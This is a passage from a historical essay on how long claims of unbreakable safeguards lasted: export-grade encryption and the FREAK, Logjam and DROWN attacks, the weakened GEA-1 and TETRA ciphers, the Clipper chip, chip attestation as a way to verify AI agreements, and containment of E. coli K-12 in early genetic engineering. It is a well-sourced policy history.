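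Foreign customers accounted for about half of American information technology companies' sales. Writing a second version of a program was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting it were not. Many companies therefore built a single product that met the export limit, much as chip makers later redesigned AI processors to stay within export limits.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration used export controls to influence what Americans could buy, because it knew companies would avoid making separate domestic and export versions. By then it was promoting key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key to encrypted messages. It had first tried a government-designed chip, and then offered easier exports to companies that built escrow into their software.

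The weakness also hurt Americans working abroad. One multinational told the National Research Council's committee about a break-in at a customer support office in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules made that difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

### What the government gained

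Officials had a more modest aim than their critics often implied. According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose much of their ability to read foreign communications, but wanted to delay that loss.

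Supporters of the controls pointed out that few people abroad used encryption and that a significant share of intercepted traffic was unencrypted. American products dominated the world market, so weakening them affected users almost everywhere. Critics answered with a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The company's researchers said the foreign products seemed about as good as the American ones.

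The committee found merit in both arguments. It agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption to a "nontrivial" degree. But Americans rarely used encryption either, although no law discouraged them, so part of the low foreign use must have had other causes. Major powers designed their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect. The survey of foreign products was also weaker than it looked, because Trusted Information Systems had brochures for all of the more than 800 products the committee considered but physical copies of fewer than a tenth. Even the brochures revealed serious mistakes, such as a British program that accepted a key of a single character, though American products were not necessarily better.

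Intelligence agencies collected huge amounts of traffic and picked out the few messages worth reading, which was easy when nearly everything was unencrypted. The committee argued that this would have become "vastly more difficult" if most people had encrypted their messages, even with 40-bit keys. Spending eight cents to break the key to one important message is trivial, but spending it on each of a billion messages that might turn out to be junk is not. The export controls may therefore have helped the agencies more by discouraging people from using encryption than by keeping keys weak enough to break.

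The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government gradually relax the export controls without abolishing them, and raise the permitted strength as technology improved. Keeping some limits would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. It also wanted companies that benefited from the looser rules to give the government full technical details of their products in confidence. Kehl and colleagues, who wrote for a group that campaigns for strong encryption, call the study's conclusions overwhelmingly pro-encryption. That fairly describes the study's general direction, but not its advice to keep some export controls.

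Nobody has published a measure of the intelligence the United States gained from the controls. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute said they had had "no discernible impact on national security" and would cost the economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The committee is more believable on national security, since most of its members could see classified evidence and judged that the controls had had some effect. The government dropped most of the controls before anyone could test the cost forecast.

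### The end of the controls

The government relaxed the limits in steps. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one. By 1999 a survey at George Washington University had found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. By then 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, had sponsored a bill to lift most of the limits. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove nearly all restrictions on retail products, whatever their key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000, although limits remained on sales to sanctioned countries and to foreign governments and armed forces.

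The weak ciphers outlasted the export rules. In the mid-1990s, engineers wrote export-grade options into the protocol that web browsers and sites use to set up a secure connection. Later versions kept these options so that old and new software could communicate. Most engineers stopped thinking about them after 2000, and few people expected to find them still in use.

### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

In March 2015, researchers led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at INRIA announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker on the network between a vulnerable browser and a vulnerable site could make them use a 512-bit export-grade key, although both supported much stronger ones. Logjam, announced in May 2015, similarly weakened a different method of agreeing keys. DROWN, announced in March 2016, exploited the 40-bit ciphers in a version of the protocol that engineers had replaced in the mid-1990s, after about a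 year.

The table gives the share of sites that were vulnerable when researchers announced each flaw. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), the Logjam figures from *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015), and the DROWN figures from Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. A trusted site has a digital certificate that browsers accept as proof of its identity.

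| Flaw | Among the million most popular sites | Among all trusted sites |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| DROWN | 25% | 22% |

David Adrian, who worked on the scans, told Threatpost (2016) that the team had not thought anyone still supported export-grade encryption. The websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still vulnerable to FREAK a week after the announcement. The National Security Agency had long been the agency most interested in keeping exported encryption weak. Researchers broke the export-grade key of its public website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). They could insert content into the site but did not reach the agency's internal network.

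These percentages count vulnerable sites, whether or not anyone exploited them. The researchers who found DROWN had no evidence that anyone had used it before their announcement. FREAK also required a vulnerable browser. When Adrian's team tested visitors' browsers on its own information page, about 18 percent of 1.2 million page loads came from vulnerable browsers, though visitors to such a page are not a random sample. Logjam affected all modern browsers because the fault was in the protocol.

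Site operators fixed FREAK quickly. The share of trusted sites at risk fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent in a week, and to 1.8 percent after a year. DROWN was harder to fix. Only about 10 percent of trusted sites still offered the obsolete protocol themselves, but others were at risk because they shared a key with another server that did, often one that handled email. Nearly four weeks after the announcement, 28 percent of all secure web servers were still vulnerable, down from 33 percent.

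The export rules were not the only cause. Programmers made mistakes that let the weak options interfere with the strong ones, and operators followed the usual advice to support every cipher for compatibility. But Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the protocol. Adrian also explains that the weakness could not stay abroad because internet traffic constantly crosses borders and a server has no technical means of telling whether a visitor is American. The false reassurance that it would stay abroad lasted about twenty years, counting from the first export-grade browsers, although the National Research Council had described the domestic problem in 1996.

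### Two ciphers weakened in secret

The specifications of an export-grade browser showed that its keys had 40 bits, but users of some other products had no warning that their encryption was weak.

GEA-1 is a cipher from the late 1990s that protected data sent between mobile phones and antennas on second-generation networks. Its designers kept the algorithm secret, but an anonymous source eventually gave it to academic researchers. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) found that the cipher gave only 40 bits of security despite its 64-bit key, which makes a search for the key about 17 million times easier than its length implies. They considered the flaw highly unlikely to have arisen by chance.

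A spokesperson for the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which designed the cipher, confirmed that it had followed export control regulations "that limited the strength of GEA-1", according to TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*. The successor, GEA-2, showed no sign of the same deliberate weakness, though the researchers found a less practical way to break it too.

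Many people relied on these second-generation networks. The first iPhone could not use anything newer, and some payment terminals still depended on them in 2022 (Leurent, 2022, *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*). Voice calls had their own weakened export cipher, A5/2. Researchers worked out its design in 1999, but the industry did not retire it until 2007.

The second discovery concerned TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s. Police forces, prisons and armies use it, as do the operators of railways, pipelines and power grids. *All cops are broadcasting*, by Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), was the first detailed public study of its security. TETRA's ciphers had been secret until then, so independent researchers could not check them. One of them, TEA1, starts with an 80-bit key and reduces it to 32 bits. The researchers, who work for the Dutch company Midnight Blue, recovered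 a key in about a minute on an ordinary laptop, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*.

Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) quotes Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, as saying that 32-bit keys were still considered relatively secure when engineers developed the standard in 1995, and reports his view that the worst an attacker could do was listen in. The claim about key length is hard to accept. A 32-bit key has 1/256 as many possible values as the 40-bit key that Doligez broke in 1995. The student's graphics computer of January 1996, at 830,000 keys a second, could have tried every 32-bit key in under an hour and a half. Midnight Blue later demonstrated its attack on a consumer laptop from 1998.

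Murgatroyd's second point is also doubtful. The researchers replied that TETRA does not check the origin of each transmission, so an attacker with the key could send messages as well as read them. On a network that controls industrial equipment, those messages could be harmful commands.

ETSI and its critics disagree about whether to call the weakness a backdoor. An ETSI spokesperson denied that it was one and said that export regulations "determine the strength of the encryption". Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 1996 report on key lengths, replied in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* (2023) that this was the very definition of a backdoor. Either way, buyers who saw an 80-bit key had no good way to learn that most of it added no security.

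Secrecy is probably the main reason these two claims lasted much longer than the one about browsers. Outsiders broke the openly labelled 40-bit keys within about three years of the 1992 agreement. The public learned about the weakness in GEA-1 after more than two decades, and about the one in TEA1 after nearly three decades. No one outside the intelligence agencies knows whether a foreign government found the weaknesses first.

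Replacing such a cipher can take years because it is built into radios that organisations keep for a long time. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Kim Zetter pointed out to Murgatroyd that infrastructure operators could not simply switch to TEA2, a stronger cipher for European emergency services. Murgatroyd replied that another cipher, TEA3, was available to some countries, but that all the ciphers were subject to export controls. In 2022 ETSI introduced three new ciphers with 192-bit keys, and in 2024 it published their designs, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

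## The Clipper chip and other tamper-resistant hardware

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered Americans a cipher far stronger than export rules normally allowed, on condition that the government kept a copy of every key. This arrangement was known as key escrow, and a microchip called Clipper was supposed to enforce it.

The Clipper plan was a response to a device AT&T announced in 1992, which fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to use the new chip instead and promised to buy a large number of the devices, and AT&T recalled the DES version.

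### How officials would recover a key

The National Research Council describes how the system was meant to work:

1. The factory gave each chip its own permanent key. The government split a copy into two parts and stored them with separate agencies, in the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury. Each part was as long as the whole key, so one part alone revealed nothing.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chips used it to encrypt the conversation with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack.
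3. The chip also sent a "law enforcement access field", a short block of data that contained its serial number and an encrypted copy of the temporary key.
4. Police with a court order for a wiretap read the serial number, collected both parts of that chip's permanent key, and used them to unlock the temporary key and listen to the call.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the Clipper chip as a way to protect private calls while preserving lawful wiretaps. Doing both depended on three technical claims: that the chip's cipher, Skipjack, was strong, that nobody could extract the secrets inside the chip, and that nobody could use the cipher without giving officials access.

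### The strength of Skipjack

Because the NSA kept Skipjack secret, cryptographers could not examine it in the usual way, so the government invited five outside experts to study it in confidence. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning et al., 1993) saw no significant risk that anyone could find a shortcut for breaking the cipher, and judged that its strength did not depend on secrecy. Its 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much in 2029 as breaking DES did in 1993, since 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.

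The review had obvious limits. The experts had about a month and acknowledged that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years of work. They mainly examined how the agency had designed and tested the cipher, and ran some of their own tests on an NSA computer with help from the agency's staff. One of the five, David Maher, was also working on AT&T's use of the chip.

Other cryptographers could examine Skipjack once the NSA published it in June 1998. Within months, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling, though it was only slightly faster than trying every key. The reviewers' judgement about shortcuts has held so far, and in 2009 researchers still knew of no attack on the full cipher.

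Their forecast about key length has held up less well. They had used DES as a benchmark because nobody had demonstrated a way to break it, and five years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation did. The foundation's machine would still have needed about 400,000 years to try every Skipjack key, but computers kept improving. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards for the US government, and its *Proposed Withdrawal of Six Federal Information Processing Standards* (2015) describes Skipjack as no longer approved for protecting sensitive government information. In *New NIST Encryption Guidelines*, Schneier (2016) saw nothing sinister in the cipher's retirement, because an 80-bit key was no longer long enough.

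Skipjack's reviewers expected no significant risk from key searches for 30 to 40 years. The government stopped approving the cipher for encryption at the end of 2010, about 17 years after the review, but standards bodies try to retire ciphers well before anyone can break them, so the withdrawal does not refute the reviewers' forecast.

### The secrets inside the chip

The government also kept Skipjack secret because anyone who knew the design could build a compatible telephone that left out the access field. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), which made the system a voluntary federal standard, argued that secrecy "assures that no one can produce devices" that use the cipher without escrow. All Clipper chips also contained the same secret key for encrypting the access field, so a laboratory that extracted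 the cipher and this key from one chip would have them for every chip.

*Clipper Chip Technology*, a technical sheet from April 1993, described the chip as resistant to reverse engineering by "a very sophisticated, well funded adversary". Ten months later NIST estimated, from a study still under way, that the chip would hold out for one to four years against specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million.

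The estimate is more useful than the original claim because it includes the attacker's time and budget. But it is not very reassuring, because a foreign intelligence agency could easily have found the $4 million needed to defeat the chip. By comparison, the government expected to spend $14 million setting up the escrow system and $16 million a year running it.

Nobody published a serious attempt to extract the chip's secrets while they still mattered. The main secret was the Skipjack algorithm, which the NSA published in 1998. In 2009 Travis Goodspeed opened a chip and photographed its circuits. His photographs do not show that anyone could read the keys stored in the chip, although Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* presents his work as evidence that it was easy to reverse-engineer. The claim about tamper resistance remains untested, at least in public.

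### What Matt Blaze found

Matt Blaze, who later co-wrote the 1996 report on key lengths, was then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him a computer card containing a related chip with all of Clipper's functions, and agreed to let him publish the results.

Blaze found that the chip's method of forcing users to send a genuine access field was weak. Someone could build a device that worked normally with other Clipper devices and used Skipjack at full strength, but left officials unable to recover the key. Doing this did not require opening the chip or learning the secrets that its tamper resistance protected. A draft of Blaze's paper leaked in May 1994, and the New York Times reported the flaw on its front page.

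NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued on 2 June, made two fair points. The flaw did not help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper users, and evading escrow could add 28 minutes to the start of a call, which few people would tolerate. But the delay mattered less for email and files, which the card Blaze tested was meant for. In 1995 Yair Frankel and Moti Yung published another way to avoid escrow, and it worked in real time.

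NIST also disclosed that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a user could disable official access with enough time and effort. Four months earlier, NIST had used the word "assures". The two statements are narrowly consistent, because the earlier one concerned people who built devices without a genuine chip. But a police chief who read the standard would not have learned of this weakness, which its designers had already accepted.

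According to its designers, the claim that users could not escape escrow was already false when the government made it. It was exposed after a little over a year, much sooner than the secret weaknesses in GEA-1 and TEA1, largely because the NSA gave an outsider the hardware and let him publish.

The five reviewers, Brickell and colleagues, had not reported the problem. NSA staff briefed them on the access field, but they published conclusions only about the cipher. They left the rest of the system for a later report because parts of it were still being designed. The White House had likewise offered outside experts access to the algorithm's details. The public evidence for Clipper was therefore strongest for the cipher, which turned out to be sound.

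Some protections for users depended on administrative procedures rather than the chip. Each chip had a permanent key that could unlock every call made with that telephone, including calls from before or after a wiretap order. When an industry group objected that engineers could prevent this, NIST replied that administrative procedures would control the use of the keys and that later chips might add technical controls. So few people used Clipper that these procedures never had a serious test.

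### Why the programme ended

Clipper telephones cost more than $1,000 each and sold badly. AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its encryption devices by early 1996, according to the National Research Council, but this total includes models without the chip. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. No other company produced a full product based on the system.

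Because the system was voluntary, criminals could use something else. Twenty individuals and an industry organisation pointed this out before the government approved the standard, and NIST answered only that the administration wanted to encourage widespread use. After Blaze discovered the flaw, NIST made the same point in its defence, arguing that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would choose a simpler method. This argument made the flaw seem less important, but it also weakened the case for Clipper.

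Experts disagree about how much the flaw mattered. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *A history of backdoors* (2015) that the flaw effectively ended Clipper, because every part of the design had to work and an elementary mistake in one part destroyed the confidence of users and police. The same article quotes Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, who objects that evading escrow took considerable effort and that the paper did not cast doubt on the security Clipper gave its users.

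Blaze thinks that the paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that escrow would have failed anyway. A growing database of users' keys would have been an attractive target for spies and thieves. Clipper also required special hardware at a time when ordinary software was making encryption almost free. NIST wanted a software version, but it was hard to stop users from altering software to remove the escrow feature.

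The timing supports Blaze's view. Months before the flaw became public, nearly all the comments NIST received from industry and individuals opposed the standard. They were not a random sample, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298. The government also kept proposing new forms of escrow for several years after 1994, which it is unlikely to have done if the flaw had ended the debate.

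Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, argue that industry decided the outcome by warning that escrow would limit the global growth of American technology companies. They also describe opposition in Congress and lawsuits against the export rules that gave the government much of its influence over companies. They interviewed only about a dozen people and acknowledge that some may have wanted to defend their own record. Still, their explanation fits the sales figures and the sequence of events better than Green's does. The flaw damaged the government's credibility, but Clipper would probably have failed anyway.

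The standard remained formally in effect until October 2015. Only one organisation commented on the plan to withdraw it, and that organisation was in favour, according to NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015).

The fear that had led to Clipper also seems to have been exaggerated, at least at first. In a classified 1992 report, quoted by Jarvis and Martin, the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and obtained the evidence in all six. They could often get what they needed from a computer at one end of the conversation. These figures leave out wiretaps that investigators did not attempt because they expected encryption to defeat them. They also predate the messaging services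 that now encrypt conversations by default, so they are evidence of a false alarm only for the first decade or so after the export controls ended.

### From smart cards to secure processors

After Clipper, companies continued to put secrets into chips and give the chips to people who might want to extract them. Smart cards, plastic cards with a small processor, protected pay television and electronic payments this way. In 1996 Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn warned in *Tamper Resistance* that attackers routinely broke such cards. They also described a weakness in a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available. They urged designers to think carefully about the consequences of relying on tamper resistance.

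Many modern server processors can run a program in a secure area, where the computer's other software cannot read its data. This is useful to a company that rents computers. The processor can also provide evidence of what software is running, which is called attestation. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and the fingerprint before sending confidential data. Anyone who obtained the key could convincingly fake this evidence for a computer running different software.

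Researchers have obtained attestation keys more than once. In 2018 Foreshadow extracted them from Intel processors using software alone, and Intel issued updates to fix the flaw. In 2025 two studies that required physical access, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, defeated protections in Intel and AMD server processors. Battering RAM used equipment costing about $50. TEE.fail used equipment costing under $1,000 and recovered Intel attestation keys. Both manufacturers responded that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

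That limit is reasonable for many business customers. A cloud company has guards, contracts and a reputation to protect, and its customers may worry more about hackers than about staff taking a server apart. The manufacturers do not claim that nobody can interfere with a program, so the 2025 studies do not refute their claim. The studies show what would happen if a rule relied on that broader claim. As with nuclear seals, the party under inspection would own the building and could work on a machine for months in private.

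### Using chips to check AI agreements

Several proposals for AI agreements would rely on attestation in this situation. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips over several months. A country might accept limits on such training if it could confirm that its rivals were following them too. Each chip could record traces of its activity and sign them. Inspectors could then use these records to check a developer's account of how it trained a model, without seeing confidential code or data.

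In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues list security features built into chips as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. They think these features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but describe the security challenges as severe. They expect that countries could probably get around the features until research makes substantial progress. Existing chips that are not secure enough might also have to be replaced.

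The inspectors would worry that the host country had extracted the chip's signing key. The host might worry that a chip designed in a rival country contained a hidden way to steal its secrets, much as Clipper's critics distrusted a secret cipher from the NSA. Baker and colleagues call for published, thoroughly vetted security designs and ways to check that a finished chip matches its design. Clipper's escrow system, by contrast, depended on keeping the cipher secret. They also call for tamper-proof enclosures around some of the servers, so the digital evidence would depend partly on a physical barrier.

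Attestation cannot reveal a data centre that inspectors do not know about, so an agreement would need other ways to find hidden chips. For known chips, much depends on how much cheating breaking one would allow. Clipper was vulnerable to a single break because every chip held the same cipher and shared key. If each AI chip had its own signing key, extracting one would let a country lie about only that chip, while a large training run uses thousands. Separate keys would help much more if each extraction took a laboratory months and millions of dollars than if a technician could repeat the job on every server with equipment costing under $1,000.

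## Weakened bacteria in the first rules on genetic engineering

In the mid-1970s, biologists claimed they could weaken a bacterium so much that it would not survive outside the laboratory. The first American rules on genetic engineering relied on this claim for many of the riskier experiments. The claim has largely held, and the danger that prompted it turned out to be much smaller than many scientists had feared.

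The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the new DNA each time it divides. Laboratories around the world already used a strain called K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. But other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and a K-12 cell carrying a toxin gene or DNA from a tumour virus might make someone ill or pass the new DNA to these hardier strains.

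### The Asilomar conference

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) traces the controversy to 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. After another biologist called to object, Berg postponed the part of the work that would have put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

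In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume genetic engineering research. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment, the use of organisms that cannot survive outside special laboratory conditions. On the last morning the conference agreed, with only four or five people voting against, that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the conference's statement as interim rules.

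Biological containment appealed to people who doubted that laboratory staff would always follow procedures. In comments collected in the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the lawyer Peter Barton Hutt argued that airlocks and filters were too vulnerable to human error, so protection had to come from the organism. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer doubted that even this would be enough, because nobody could retrieve an organism once it had escaped. He wanted scientists to use a microbe not associated with people or animals. Berg replied that *E. coli* was the best candidate for a safe system because scientists knew it better than any alternative, and that people could imagine equally frightening scenarios for any other organism.

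### One in 100 million

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that they ruled out some experiments for the time being, including any with DNA from dangerous pathogens or genes for very powerful toxins. Other experiments required set levels of both physical and biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, which was ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required one of the country's very few sealed facilities.

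The biological levels applied to K-12 together with a vector, the piece of DNA that carries the foreign DNA into the cell.

| Level | Requirement | Position in January 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, with vectors that rarely spread to other bacteria | Already available |
| EK2 | A weakened system in which the foreign DNA survives no more than one time in 100 million outside special laboratory conditions | NIH had certified three systems |
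| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments | Nobody had submitted one |

Work with random fragments of DNA from most mammals, for example, required P3 and EK2. For primate DNA, it required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Since no EK3 system existed, only the few laboratories with a P4 facility could do the primate work.

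The limit of one in 100 million covered foreign DNA that persisted because the original bacterium survived or because it passed the DNA to another bacterium. The guidelines' drafters chose this number because it was "a realistic measurable entity", not because they had estimated how much escape would be harmful. Practicality had also shaped the 20 percent line for uranium, but the biological limit came with a test. Testers were supposed to choose the conditions most favourable to survival that could occur in nature.

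Singer expected a typical laboratory accident to involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escaped, and each had a one in 100 million chance of surviving, the chance that any would survive was about one in 100,000. But a litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, and 10,000 of those could survive without exceeding the one-in-100-million limit. Time's *Doomsday* put it more simply, telling readers that the bacteria would be so disabled that they "would die almost instantly" outside their special broth.

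### Building chi-1776

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had responded to the 1974 appeal by stopping some of his own experiments and sending colleagues a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter restrictions. He then built chi-1776, the bacterium used in two of the three certified systems.

Curtiss added defects to K-12 over a series of strains. CGSC, a collection that keeps *E. coli* strains for researchers, lists more than a dozen genetic changes in the great-grandparent of chi-1776. That ancestor could not make diaminopimelic acid, which *E. coli* needs for its cell wall, so it had to be supplied with the acid even in a rich broth. Chi-1776 also needed a supply of thymine, a building block of DNA. Because the strain had several defects, a single mutation was unlikely to restore its ability to live in the wild. The draft guidelines also advised people building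 such strains to delete genes where possible, since a bacterium cannot easily repair a gene that is missing.

The same defects made the strain hard to work with and keep alive. According to CGSC, a related Curtiss strain needs two supplements even in rich broth and stores poorly in a refrigerator. Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, presents the cells' fragility as an advantage because they break open easily when a scientist wants to recover the DNA.

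NIH enforced certification even when the certified option was less safe. In March 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, destroyed bacteria containing a cloned rat insulin gene because the director had not yet certified the vector he used, although the NIH committee had approved it. He repeated the experiment with a certified vector that was technically worse and less safe.

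Engineers still use Curtiss's approach. *Systems and synthetic biology-driven engineering of live bacterial therapeutics* describes bacteria that the company Synlogic developed as medicines. These bacteria also need added diaminopimelic acid to survive.

### The evidence that the danger was small

NIH conceded in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". The scientists judged that harmful bacteria were very unlikely to escape and, separately, that an escape would probably do little or no damage.

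Some theory supported the second judgment. Foreign genes usually burden a bacterium, so it grows more slowly than its competitors. NIH calculated that if an engineered strain made up 90 percent of a population but grew 10 percent more slowly than its natural counterpart, its share would fall to one in a million after 207 generations. At one generation an hour, that takes less than nine days. Genes for antibiotic resistance were an obvious exception, because they could help a bacterium spread.

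Researchers had also tested ordinary K-12 directly by feeding billions of the bacteria to people and calves. K-12 usually failed to settle in the gut, although some cells came out alive. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its DNA to other gut bacteria. When Anderson asked the panel that had drafted the proposals on bacteria which of its members had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience.

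Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director when it issued the guidelines, later agreed that this was a serious gap. He wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the drafters had especially lacked advice from experts on infection, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen.

Those experts met in June 1977 at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics. By October, one of the scientists behind the 1974 appeal was describing specialists' agreement on this as virtually unanimous. Curtiss changed his mind too and, according to the National Library of Medicine, called for easier rules on K-12. The Falmouth conclusion left open whether an individual laboratory worker might fall ill and whether other organisms would be as harmless, so it did not show that genetic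 engineering in general was safe.

Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had urged NIH to carry out the most feared experiments itself, in a P4 laboratory. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH planned one with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Polyoma infects mice easily, so even a small amount of working virus should show up. Opponents sued to block the study, but in March 1978 a court refused to stop it.

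The researchers put polyoma DNA into weakened K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Injecting mice with some forms of the purified recombinant DNA did infect them, though far less readily than the virus itself did. Critics saw these infections as proof that the hazard was real. The researchers saw the low rate as evidence that growing the virus's DNA in K-12 made it less dangerous. Their reading was the better one for the accidents people had worried about, which involved swallowing bacteria. However, the experiments tested only one mouse virus, so they could not settle the risk for every gene that someone might insert.

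The polyoma results, published in 1979, came too late to explain the first relaxation. The NIH committee had proposed the revision in September 1977, a few months after Falmouth. Hearings and legal reviews took more than a year, and the new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, reduced the containment required for others and set a procedure for further changes. The false alarm had lasted about four and a half years from the 1974 appeal, and some of the people who raised it had helped to correct it.

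Today most cloning in *E. coli* K-12 is exempt from the guidelines, except with DNA from the more dangerous groups of pathogens, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026). *Appendix I. Biological Containment* still included the EK2 test in the 2002 version of the guidelines, after most of the need for it had passed.

### Why the claim held

Decades of cloning have done no known harm, probably mainly because K-12 was a poor candidate for a pathogen to begin with. The numerical test cannot explain this record, because most of the work used ordinary K-12, which never had to pass it. The test did give Curtiss a target and other people something to check, which the makers of many seals never had.

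Outside certification probably helped, though it was less independent than it looked. The NIH director certified each system using data from its builder and the advice of a committee that included Curtiss. Nobody appears to have been hired to try to disprove his safety claims, as the Los Alamos team was for claims about seals.

Planned revision deserves less credit than it often gets. The 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year, but Fredrickson admits that NIH had included no way to change them, and the rules were "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The procedure that allowed steady revision came out of the controversy. It later let NIH revise the rules to fit the evidence, which never happened with the 20 percent line.

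Nobody was trying to defeat the safeguard. Mutation and gene transfer could undo Curtiss's work, but only by chance, whereas someone attacking a seal or a cipher looks for its weak point. Laboratory tests could therefore give a fair idea of how the bacteria would behave after an accident, but little idea of what would happen if someone deliberately fed them the nutrients they lacked.

Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the absence of later accidents, because the participants could not have known there would be none. That is fair to the participants, although they could have given more weight to what Anderson and Smith told them.

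The absence of accidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. By 1978 American scientists had completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA, with no known harm. Suppose each had the same independent chance, p, of causing a detectable accident. The probability of seeing none in 250 is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 1.2 percent. So that record could not rule out a rate of one accident per hundred investigations. The far larger number of investigations since then rules out such a high rate for routine cloning, but is much weaker evidence about rare kinds of experiment, or about illnesses that nobody would think to trace to a laboratory. And if the bacteria carried nothing dangerous, some may have escaped and survived without anyone noticing. Tests of the crippled strains are still the best evidence that they die outside the laboratory.

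### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists now face a similar decision about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

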